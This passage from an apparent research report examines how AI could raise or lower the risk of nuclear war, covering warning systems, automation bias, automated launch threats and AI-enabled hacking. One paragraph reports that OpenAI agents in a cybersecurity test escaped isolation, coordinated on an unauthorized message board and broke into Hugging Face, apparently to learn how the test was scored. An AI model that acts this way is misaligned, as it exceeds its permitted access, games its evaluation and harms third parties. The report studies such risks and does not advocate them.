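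Even these figures may overstate how much AI would help. Under an exponential distribution, an alarm that is still unexplained after ten minutes is as likely to be explained in the next minute as a new one. In practice, the alarms that last longest are probably the hardest to explain, and software trained on ordinary cases may do little to speed up the process. For a missile fired from a submarine close to the coast, AI may not be able to save any time. Moving submarines away from the other side's coast would help more than AI. When Barrett and colleagues assumed that both countries did this and each believed the other had, the median risk fell from 0.9% to 0.3% a year.

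AI could also make the sensors less independent. In Marsh's calculation, satellites and radar produce a joint false alarm once in about 20,000 years. If one AI model interpreted the data from both, a single mistake could produce two matching reports. If that happened with only 1 in 100 false alarms from the satellites, joint false alarms would occur about once a century.

The model leaves out how better detection can also deter a surprise attack, since a rival that expects the warning system to work has less reason to try one. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues that AI could reduce missed attacks as well as false alarms, and that a first strike may be more likely to succeed if the warning system misses it.

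The risk of inadvertent war also depends on how often crises occur. If leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, doubling the rate of crises roughly doubles the risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) considers how AI might draw great powers into other countries' wars, for example when an autonomous weapon misidentifies its target. It judges that AI is somewhat likely to increase the risk of great-power conflict, partly because disinformation could hamper attempts to calm a crisis, but it leaves open whether better communication and warning tools would offset the increase.

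### Fourteen ways to start a nuclear war

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) extends the approach from false alarms to all nuclear wars between states. The model has two main branches, one for deliberate first strikes, including those that follow an unintended escalation, and one for inadvertent war. Each branch contributes the rate of events that could provoke a launch, multiplied by the probability that such an event does.

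The branches divide into 14 scenarios, and Baum and colleagues assigned 60 historical incidents to them, including the bombing of Japan. The table adds the most direct ways AI could affect each scenario.

| Scenario | Incidents | Possible effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Direct conventional war, deliberate escalation | 11 | Advice to leaders; tracking of enemy launchers |
| Proxy war, deliberate escalation | 9 | Advice to leaders |
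| Crisis, deliberate escalation | 9 | Advice to leaders; fear of a rival's lead in AI |
| Direct conventional war, inadvertent escalation | 2 | Autonomous weapons that strike nuclear forces by mistake |
| Proxy war, inadvertent escalation | 0 | Autonomous weapons that strike a great power's forces |
| Crisis, inadvertent escalation | 3 | Forged or garbled messages |
| Unauthorized detonation | 4 | Hacking of launch controls |
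| Detonation of a bomb built by a nonstate group | 4 | Probably small |
| Accidental detonation at home | 3 | Probably small |
| Accidental detonation abroad | 0 | Probably small |
| Military exercise that looks like an attack | 3 | Better or worse reading of troop movements |
| Nonmilitary event that looks like an attack | 7 | Better or worse reading of sensor data |
| Human error in the warning system | 3 | Fewer manual steps, but new ways to misuse software |
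| Technical fault in the warning system | 2 | Earlier detection of faults, but new kinds of fault |

AI could plausibly have a direct effect on 11 of the 14 scenarios. Only the last four scenarios concern false alarms, and they account for 15 of the 60 incidents, so even a perfect warning system would not affect most of the scenarios or incidents in the table.

The incident counts cannot be treated as probabilities. Baum and colleagues searched some categories more thoroughly than others, and they found more cases involving the United States because it is relatively open about them. They did not estimate how close each incident came to war, a question historians dispute, so they did not calculate an overall risk.

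The individual cases are more informative about what AI would have to do well. In 1960 a new American radar system in Greenland reported the rising moon as a Soviet missile attack, with 99.9% certainty. Officers at NORAD doubted the report because they had no other evidence of an attack and because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Software that analyzed only radar signals could not have taken Khrushchev's location into account, however accurate it was on its test data.

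A list of past incidents also cannot include failures that nobody has seen yet. The National Academies committee wrote in its 2024 report that a reliable risk analysis must describe, in principle, every path from the present to the outcome. This is difficult for systems that have run for decades, and harder for AI systems whose errors may not resemble those of people or older machines.

### An estimate of AI's effect across several routes

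In *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023), Oliver Guest of the research organization Rethink Priorities tentatively estimated that four pathways involving narrow AI (systems built for limited tasks) together make nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely than it would be without them. Guest attributed about 45% of the increase to fear of losing second-strike capability, 30% to giving AI some authority over launches, 20% to a degraded information environment (including hacked warning systems and deepfakes), and 5% to autonomous conventional weapons.

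The 30% increase is relative, not a rise of 30 percentage points. At the median expert's rate of 0.26% a year, the risk over 30 years is about 7.5%. If that were the risk without the four pathways, Guest's estimate would raise it to about 9.8%. Weaker second-strike capability would account for roughly one of the additional 2.3 percentage points, and bad information for half a point.

Guest based these numbers on subjective judgment, without a formal model, and published them in a blog post that drew mostly on reading from early 2022. Guest assumed that no AI would arrive that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Guest also gave reasons to doubt each of the larger effects. An attacker that could find a rival's mobile missiles might still be unable to destroy them all at once. A government that wanted to look certain to retaliate could merely pretend to have automated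 its launch decision, since its rivals would struggle to check.

The post covers only ways AI could raise the risk, so the 30% is not an estimate of AI's net effect. Guest suggested that further research could add ways AI might lower the risk, but was not convinced by an article arguing that AI could strengthen nuclear stability.

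## Human control of the decision to launch

Almost a third of the increase in Guest's estimate came from giving AI some authority over launches. The usual response to this danger is to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Most of the major nuclear powers have pledged to do this but have not agreed on what the pledge means in practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a workshop report from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank. Even a president who gives every launch order in person could depend on software for all the information behind it.

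### Authority without evidence

A leader could have formal authority over a launch but no independent evidence of whether an attack is real. For example, the leader's screen might show only that an attack is under way, with 98% confidence, and that the missiles will land in 12 minutes. Software has combined the satellite and radar data, and nobody in the room has looked at the original signals. If the software is wrong, nothing on the screen will show it. The leader could still refuse to launch, but only out of a general distrust of such warnings, which would be just as strong if the attack were real. The NORAD officers who doubted the moonrise alarm of 1960 had independent evidence, because they knew that Khrushchev was in New York.

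Computer output can also look like independent evidence when it isn't. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. People made all the decisions, but the program's biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

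Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, was a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the country's leaders. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and then found no working communications link to the leadership, it transferred the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Boulanin (2018), in *The Promise and Perils of Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Stability*, calls Dead Hand fully automated, while Schwartz and Horowitz call it semiautomated because of that official.

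Dead Hand kept a human in the loop by the literal definition, but the official would probably have known little beyond what the system reported and that Moscow did not answer. In its favor, Dead Hand required both an explosion and a loss of contact, so one faulty sensor could not have triggered it. It also did not depend on detecting missiles in flight. A leader who trusted it had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow anyway if the warning proved true.

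In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov had no authority to launch anything, but he had grounds to doubt a satellite warning of five American missiles. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with so few, and that the satellite system was new. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, he decided not to report the warning up the chain of command. Soviet leaders might have held back even if he had. If software had been doing Petrov's job and had passed the alarm on, a human in Moscow would still have made the launch decision. That would have satisfied the rule requiring a human in the loop, even though the check that worked that night was gone. Human control of a launch therefore depends on someone along the chain being able to discover a machine's mistake in time and get others to listen.

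### Where nuclear forces use AI now

American nuclear forces already use older, rule-based AI, for instance to combine data from several command centers for early warning. The Federation of American Scientists thinks they are probably exploring machine learning, but finds it unclear whether they are considering generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. Much of the command network is too old to run such systems. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department is still working on some of these uses, such as protecting the nuclear command network from hackers, but is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work.

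This makes an AI-controlled launch unlikely in the near future. But AI could still influence what leaders believe in a crisis through intelligence analysis and planning, even if nobody counts those as nuclear systems. The 2025 workshop raised a similar concern. Nuclear and conventional forces share sensors and networks, so an AI analysis produced for one purpose could be used for the other.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) summarizes a later roundtable whose participants sorted the possible uses of AI into eight groups, from weapons research and maintenance to advice for the president and launch itself. They thought research might carry relatively little risk and decision support could carry extreme risk. They also rejected being simply for or against AI, because many risky uses have a counterpart that could reduce risk.

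### Scarce data and unexpected errors

Machine learning software finds patterns in examples, and nobody has examples of a nuclear attack on a country with a modern warning system. This hardly matters for some tasks, such as recognizing a rising missile, because decades of missile tests and space launches have left records of what one looks like. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with those records. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. If the software works, operators will have fewer false tracks to rule out.

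The records are much less useful for judging whether a launch is an attack, because that judgment depends on the political and military situation, which Agahi thinks AI systems may not understand. The lack of data is therefore a strong argument against relying on AI to assess an adversary's intentions, but a weaker one against using it to detect missiles.

Detection programs are also hard to test. Suppose one classifies 1,000 recorded events without a mistake. Its true error rate could still be 0.3%, because a program with that error rate would pass such a test about one time in 20. With 100 alarms a year, which is within the range NORAD once reported, it would produce one wrong answer about every three years. This calculation assumes that future alarms will resemble the recorded ones, but in a war the enemy would be launching decoys and jamming sensors. Boulanin expected nuclear-armed states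 to adopt machine learning slowly because its workings are opaque and its reliability is hard to certify.

Older equipment fails in unexpected ways too, as the moonrise alarm and the faulty chip of 1980 showed. AI might catch some of these failures. Agahi describes software that looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings and alerts operators when a sensor is probably broken. This seems to be one of the safer uses of AI in warning, because it gives people a reason to doubt an alarm. It could still do harm if it led operators to dismiss the signs of a real attack. Lin (2025), in slides for the Pugwash movement of scientists, says that adding AI to a nuclear function does not necessarily improve or harm it.

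### How readily people defer to machines

Automation bias can lead a person to fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission) or to follow its bad advice (an error of commission). The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

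*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft with some features obscured, and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

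Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched answers. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence. People who had misjudged every practice aircraft switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Because switching after correct advice is a good decision, these figures measure how much people relied on AI but not how often it misled them.

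To study mistakes directly, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds, in which people could check the advice against the picture. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct, and civilians did so in 9%. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, according to a statistical model that adjusts for skill and AI background. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was thoroughly tested and 4.6% when it wasn't, while testing made a negligible difference for civilians.

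In both groups, people kept their own answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure may be too high. They say they analyzed only trials in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 trials are about what one would expect from including every easier round with AI advice. Many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice may have already agreed with it. The same problem would make the rates for wrong advice too low.

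The gap between cadets and civilians is still encouraging. Military training is a plausible explanation, but the gap could also exist because the cadets volunteered or because they took the survey three years after the civilians. The experiment is also an optimistic model of a nuclear alarm, because participants could check the advice against a picture. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because nobody could verify the advice in them, and a leader with only a summary would be equally unable to verify it.

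Reliable software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varies. A good warning system would be right nearly all the time, so its operators would get little practice catching its mistakes. Participants in the 2025 workshop also worried that people who rely on AI gradually lose the skills they would need if it failed.

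An organization's procedures can also lead operators to defer to machines. In 2003, two accidents involving American Patriot air defense missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame both machine and human failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Training individual operators to be more skeptical would not fix a procedure of trusting the machine.

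*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary published by AI Frontiers, argues that political leaders have plenty of confidence in their own judgment and would neither hand over the most important decision of their lives nor blindly follow a machine's advice. This is persuasive about openly delegating the decision to AI, but less so about briefings, because a leader who doesn't know which parts of a briefing came from software cannot decide to distrust them.

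### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The US military used AI in the war to analyze intelligence and identify targets. Agahi cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI without adequately verifying the underlying intelligence.

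The main American targeting system was Maven, which uses Palantir software to combine intelligence and identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an army unit with Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to AI Frontiers, US forces struck more than 10,000 Iranian targets in the first four weeks, an average of one every four minutes. Many people worked in parallel, so this average is not the time spent on each target.

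Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to the strike on the school. Press accounts citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI (Newsweek, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

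The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Until it does, outsiders cannot tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target, or what the people who approved the strike saw and how long they had to check it. Outdated intelligence could have misled analysts working without AI. If the accounts of ignored warnings are right, evidence of the mistake existed, but the people who approved the strike either did not receive it or were not persuaded by it. Human approval would then have been a weak safeguard, whether or not the software was at fault.

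### Speed and deliberation

Nuclear planners have long hoped that automation would give leaders more time. Boulanin notes that in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union began to automate threat detection and the planning of how to transmit launch orders, so that decision-makers could concentrate on whether to launch. Participants in the 2025 workshop discussed the same aim, but some feared that AI would leave leaders less time, because quick analyses encourage quick decisions. The workshop report adds that governments can gain decision time in other ways, some less risky, and recommends comparing these before adopting AI.

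Delay has some value in itself. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 roundtable argued that slow human channels such as diplomacy can calm a crisis. AI Frontiers adds that leaders tend to settle on the first ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its first days, before longer discussion led officials to drop them. A few extra minutes from faster software could help officers explain a false alarm, but would not allow that kind of discussion.

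Even with accurate information and time to read it, people may give too little weight to how many civilians a nuclear strike would kill. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city would end sooner, with no further American troop deaths. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war, compared with 27.6% when it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin call this insensitivity to large numbers psychic numbing.

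When participants saw both strikes side by side, support for the deadlier one fell to 5.1%, but support for using one or the other rose to 40%, mostly because the smaller strike now looked moderate. The list of options changed people's choices even though every casualty figure was accurate, so software that drafts such lists could influence a leader without making a factual error. It could also present options in a way that reduces numbing, and some workshop participants hoped that AI would correct human biases. The survey asked ordinary Americans about a fictional war, so it is only indirect evidence about presidents.

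Slovic and Lin also imagine a case in which AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official suspects that the adversary is preparing to act. A more accurate detector would not help here, because the uncertainty is about what the movement means.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government could also remove people from the launch decision to make a threat more believable. A nuclear-armed rival is hard to threaten because it knows that carrying out the threat would invite retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins if the other driver can still swerve. An automated launch system might work the same way, since it would not call off the launch at the last moment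 unless someone had programmed it to.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. All participants first read a vague warning, then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed that line. In one version of the threat, Putin would order the launch, and in the other, an AI system linked to Russia's warning sensors would launch automatically. Members of the public read one version, and members of Parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin.

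| Participants | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Reluctance to cross the line | Fear of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | Higher | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs, 2024 | No clear difference (39% and 39%) | Higher | No clear difference |

In the first experiment, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the line after an automated threat, compared with 11% after a non-automated one. The second experiment, with MPs, used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. MPs were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, although they did not think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may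 have felt less sure of their estimates, or expected that backing down from a machine would be easier to justify.

In a more recent article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. This accurately describes the first experiment, but only one of those effects was clear in each of the other two. Automation had much less effect on the MPs, the most relevant group, than the scenario's frightening premise might suggest. The scenario also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove to its rivals that its system was on, and some might treat the threat as a bluff.

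Automating the launch decision could tempt a weaker state even if it made nuclear threats only modestly more believable. A government with strong conventional forces can defend a conquest without such threats, but one that expects to lose a conventional war depends on them, and automation might seem cheaper than a larger arsenal. If it also feared a strike on its leadership, it could present the system as purely defensive. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Dead Hand as defensive because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation, and note that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have proposed an American equivalent. Rivals would have trouble telling whether such a system was meant to guarantee retaliation or to support threats. The 2025 workshop warned that states may assume the worst, believing that an adversary has connected its warning sensors directly to its weapons.

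The main drawback is that nobody could do what Petrov did. Suppose false alarms convincing enough to trigger the system occur 0.4 times a year, the illustrative rate used earlier for alarms that reach leaders. If a government switched the system on for a 30-day crisis, the chance of a launch on a false alarm would be about 3%. The chance would probably be higher in practice, because a crisis brings more real military activity that could be mistaken for an attack.

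## Cyberattack on nuclear command and civil infrastructure

An attacker who broke into the computers that relay sensor data to a leader could affect a launch decision without tampering with a weapon. Acton (2020) writes in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that nuclear networks are almost certainly among the most secure anywhere, but that technical experts broadly agree perfect security is impossible.

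### How hacking could lead toward nuclear war

A cyberattack could blind a warning system by cutting off the data from its satellites and radars while the sensors themselves keep working. A state might do this just before striking its rival's nuclear forces, so officers may take a sudden loss of data as a sign of attack, which is dangerous when no strike is coming. Unlike bomb damage, a hack may also look like an ordinary malfunction. Conversely, Acton points out that operators may blame hackers for a fault that would otherwise be their own responsibility.

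An attacker could also feed the system false data. Stuxnet, a virus that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. False data in a warning system could hide a real attack or make it look as if one were under way. A state has little reason to fake an attack by its own missiles, since the victim might retaliate. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight would have a motive, but officers compare satellite and radar data, so it would have to fake both consistently.

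Discovering an intrusion could be dangerous even if the intruder did no damage. Most cyberattacks require someone to enter the network beforehand and prepare, and *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that the network's operator often cannot tell this preparation from spying. Even if analysts prove that a piece of malware can only spy, an attacker could use the same security hole until the operator closes it. In a crisis, a government might break into its rival's network only to reassure itself that the rival is not readying its nuclear weapons, and the rival might read the break-in as preparation for a first strike.

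Acton doubts that hackers could permanently shut down a nuclear command system. States have several overlapping systems and could find non-electronic ways to send orders, so a cyberattack would at best be a "pause button". But a good cyberattack is hard to detect, so finding no sign of one would not reassure a government much. It might remove the electronic locks on its weapons for fear that hackers could jam them, or give more officers the authority to launch, despite the risk of unauthorized use.

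In a wargame with 580 players, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*) found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities gave players no immediate incentive to strike first. Players in a game do not face real destruction, but the result is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that a government will launch as soon as it doubts its command network.

### Entanglement

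Many satellites, radars and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, a condition called entanglement. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) argues that this could turn a conventional war into a nuclear one that neither side intended.

Suppose that Russia, in a conventional war with the United States, disables a satellite that helps American forces track conventional missiles and also warns them of nuclear attack. Russia wants to win the battle, but American officers see part of their nuclear warning system fail and may conclude that a nuclear strike is next. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning". It could happen even though the United States does not fear losing its whole deterrent. American policy explicitly leaves open a nuclear response to a conventional attack on nuclear command systems, and even threatening one could make the crisis worse.

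A later essay, *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019), gives four reasons why this risk is growing between the United States and both Russia and China. Conventional and cyber weapons can threaten more of the command system. Nuclear forces rely increasingly on shared equipment, at least in the United States. American cost-cutting since the Cold War has removed backups. And all three countries are planning for conventional wars in which they would attack an enemy's command networks. New weapons can also entangle systems that were once separate. For example, Russia's warning satellites may have had no part in conventional war until now, but they would be the best means of detecting American hypersonic gliders, which would give the United States a reason to attack the satellites.

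Entanglement could also protect shared systems if rivals avoid attacking them for fear of a nuclear response. The United States tried to deter such attacks in 2018 by threatening a nuclear response, but Acton thinks the threat may be too disproportionate to be believed. The protection also depends on military planners taking escalation into account. The Nautilus Institute's *Communication Disruption Attacks on NC3* argues that American plans for attacking enemy communications fail to consider it.

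In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that central hubs make a network more efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation, while complexity makes accidents more likely. An AI system that combined all warning data in one place would be such a hub.

### What AI hackers can do

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Anthropic initially gave it only to selected organizations so they could secure their software.

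Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on two separate skills, finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organizations rose to 3.6 times the 2025 level in May, but spending on the search also rose, since Anthropic's program offered up to $100 million in credits. In curl, one of the world's most heavily audited code libraries, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

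These benchmark results are weak evidence about nuclear networks. Several of the benchmarks gave the model a description of a known flaw in widely used software, and one switched off the standard protections. The code of nuclear command networks is not public, so an attacker must first learn what is on the network and how its parts connect, and usually cannot rehearse the attack. AI could save much of the labor after that, but only if the attacker had this information. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found significant improvement in multi-step attacks on simulated networks, but the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Later models are stronger. In September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that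 only trusted testers would at first get its most powerful hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Isolation and age protect parts of nuclear command, though not completely. Three Russian experts, including a former general in the missile forces, wrote that their country's system is probably invulnerable to cyberattack because it is isolated. Another influential Russian scholar called cyber weapons probably the most dangerous new threat to it. Isolation removes the easiest way in, but Stuxnet reached a plant whose control network was not connected to the internet. Old equipment offers fewer digital ways in, and AI models were probably trained on little code of the kind it runs. But it is hard to repair, and modernization is gradually replacing it with the digital technology that AI models handle best.

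In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

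The Hugging Face break-in mainly illustrates the risk of blaming the wrong party, because nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack. If American agents got into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might trace them to American computers and would then have to decide whether to believe the intrusion was an accident. The break-in does not show that agents could enter a nuclear network, since Hugging Face is an internet company.

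### The December cryptographic findings

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and are not an immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026). They have told the US government about the flaws but are withholding their methods.

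Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. An attacker who could decrypt a rival's messages might learn where its mobile missiles are, and one who could impersonate the sender might be able to forge orders or software updates. The announcement does not show that anyone can do either to a nuclear force. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, and nuclear networks may use different ones.

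Governments are nevertheless treating the findings as a military matter. Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had urged operators of national security systems, including military command systems, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, according to Otto (2026) in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is valid and affects algorithms now in use. Its technology chief expected exploitation to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

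The secrecy could also affect stability. Russia and China know that Washington has details of a flaw in current codes, but they don't know which codes are affected. A cautious planner in Moscow might assume that the Americans can read more than they can.

### Why the time before repairs matters

AI can help defenders at least as much as attackers in the long run, because once a flaw is repaired, no one can exploit it. The security company Palo Alto Networks told Anthropic's program that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks. The replacement cryptography already exists, and about 70% of British internet traffic uses it. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because people can still reject weak new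 methods before relying on them. In July, for instance, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme.

The new standards are not certain to be secure either. In November Anthropic reported a theoretical quantum attack on the kind of mathematics behind two of them. A group of cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take vastly more computation than earlier ones, which are already far from feasible. They recommend continuing the transition, preferably with hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics.

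Defenders benefit only once they install the repairs. Suppose software makers announce 100 serious flaws a month, each with a repair, and an organization takes 30 days to install each one. At any moment it is exposed to about 100 known flaws. If AI raises the number to 360 a month, the increase Epoch AI measured in May, the organization is exposed to about 360, and it would have to cut its installation time to about eight days to bring that back to 100. A published repair also helps attackers locate the flaw, and AI that writes exploits faster leaves defenders less time to install the repair. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August of "a limited window" to strengthen defenses.

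Nuclear systems are likely to be slow to repair, because engineers must check that a change will not cause a false alarm or block an order. Some equipment that handles sensitive information cannot be updated, and the NSA has told operators to decide what to do about it. New products bought for American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 2027, but the federal transition does not have to be complete until 2030. Until then, an attacker who has found a way in has a reason to use it early, because it may soon be closed.

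New cryptography also cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an NSA warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An expired launch code would be worthless to them, but old messages about submarine patrols or network layouts could stay useful for years.

### Could an attack on power, water or finance kill millions?

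No known cyberattack on infrastructure has come close to causing a catastrophe. In December 2015 hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and workers restored it within hours by operating equipment manually.

Natural disasters are a better guide to what a long outage could do. Researchers at George Washington University estimated in 2018 that Hurricane Maria caused 2,975 excess deaths over about six months among Puerto Rico's roughly 3.3 million people. Some homes there had no power for most of a year. The same death rate across the United States would mean about 300,000 deaths. Reaching 10 million, the threshold for a nuclear catastrophe in the main expert survey, would take a rate more than 30 times higher.

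The comparison could be too optimistic. Puerto Rico received help from the mainland, while a country that lost power everywhere might run out of fuel, clean water and food before help arrived. But the hurricane also destroyed homes and roads, which a cyberattack would not do. Attackers would also have to disable many separately run utilities and keep them down for months while engineers worked to restore them. AI makes it easier to attack many targets at once, and utilities that share software can fail together, but AI does less to stop crews from repairing equipment or running it manually.

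Water systems are mostly local, which limits how many people one attack can reach. A financial collapse would kill more indirectly, by interrupting wages, trade and food supplies, and governments could ration essentials while banks recovered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cautions that evidence for one step, such as a successful intrusion, does not establish later ones, such as failure to recover. An infrastructure attack that kills thousands is plausible, but there is little evidence that one could kill 10 million people by itself. Such an attack might be more dangerous as a cause of war. During the Cold War the US Air Force worried about attacks on the telephone network and power grid as well as command centers, so a government could mistake a blackout for the start of a military attack.

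### Forged video and messages

In December 2016, Pakistan's defense minister responded to a fabricated story about an Israeli nuclear threat by publicly reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear state too (*Reading Fake News, Pakistani Minister Directs Nuclear Threat at Israel*, The New York Times, 2016). AI makes more convincing forgeries easier to produce, including video of a president announcing a strike. A forgery alone would probably not cause a launch, since warning systems would show no missiles and leaders could contact each other if they had a secure line. But it could inflame public opinion or mislead an officer who had lost contact with the capital. Leaders might also dismiss a genuine message as fake, which would be especially harmful if it was an offer to stop fighting.

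## Whether AI could make a disarming first strike possible

A disarming first strike destroys so much of a rival's nuclear force that the rival can no longer inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. Strategists call the strike "splendid" if nothing survives. A state has a secure second strike if no rival could disarm it in a first strike. Submarines and mobile launchers provide that security because they are hard to find, and AI might make them easier to find.

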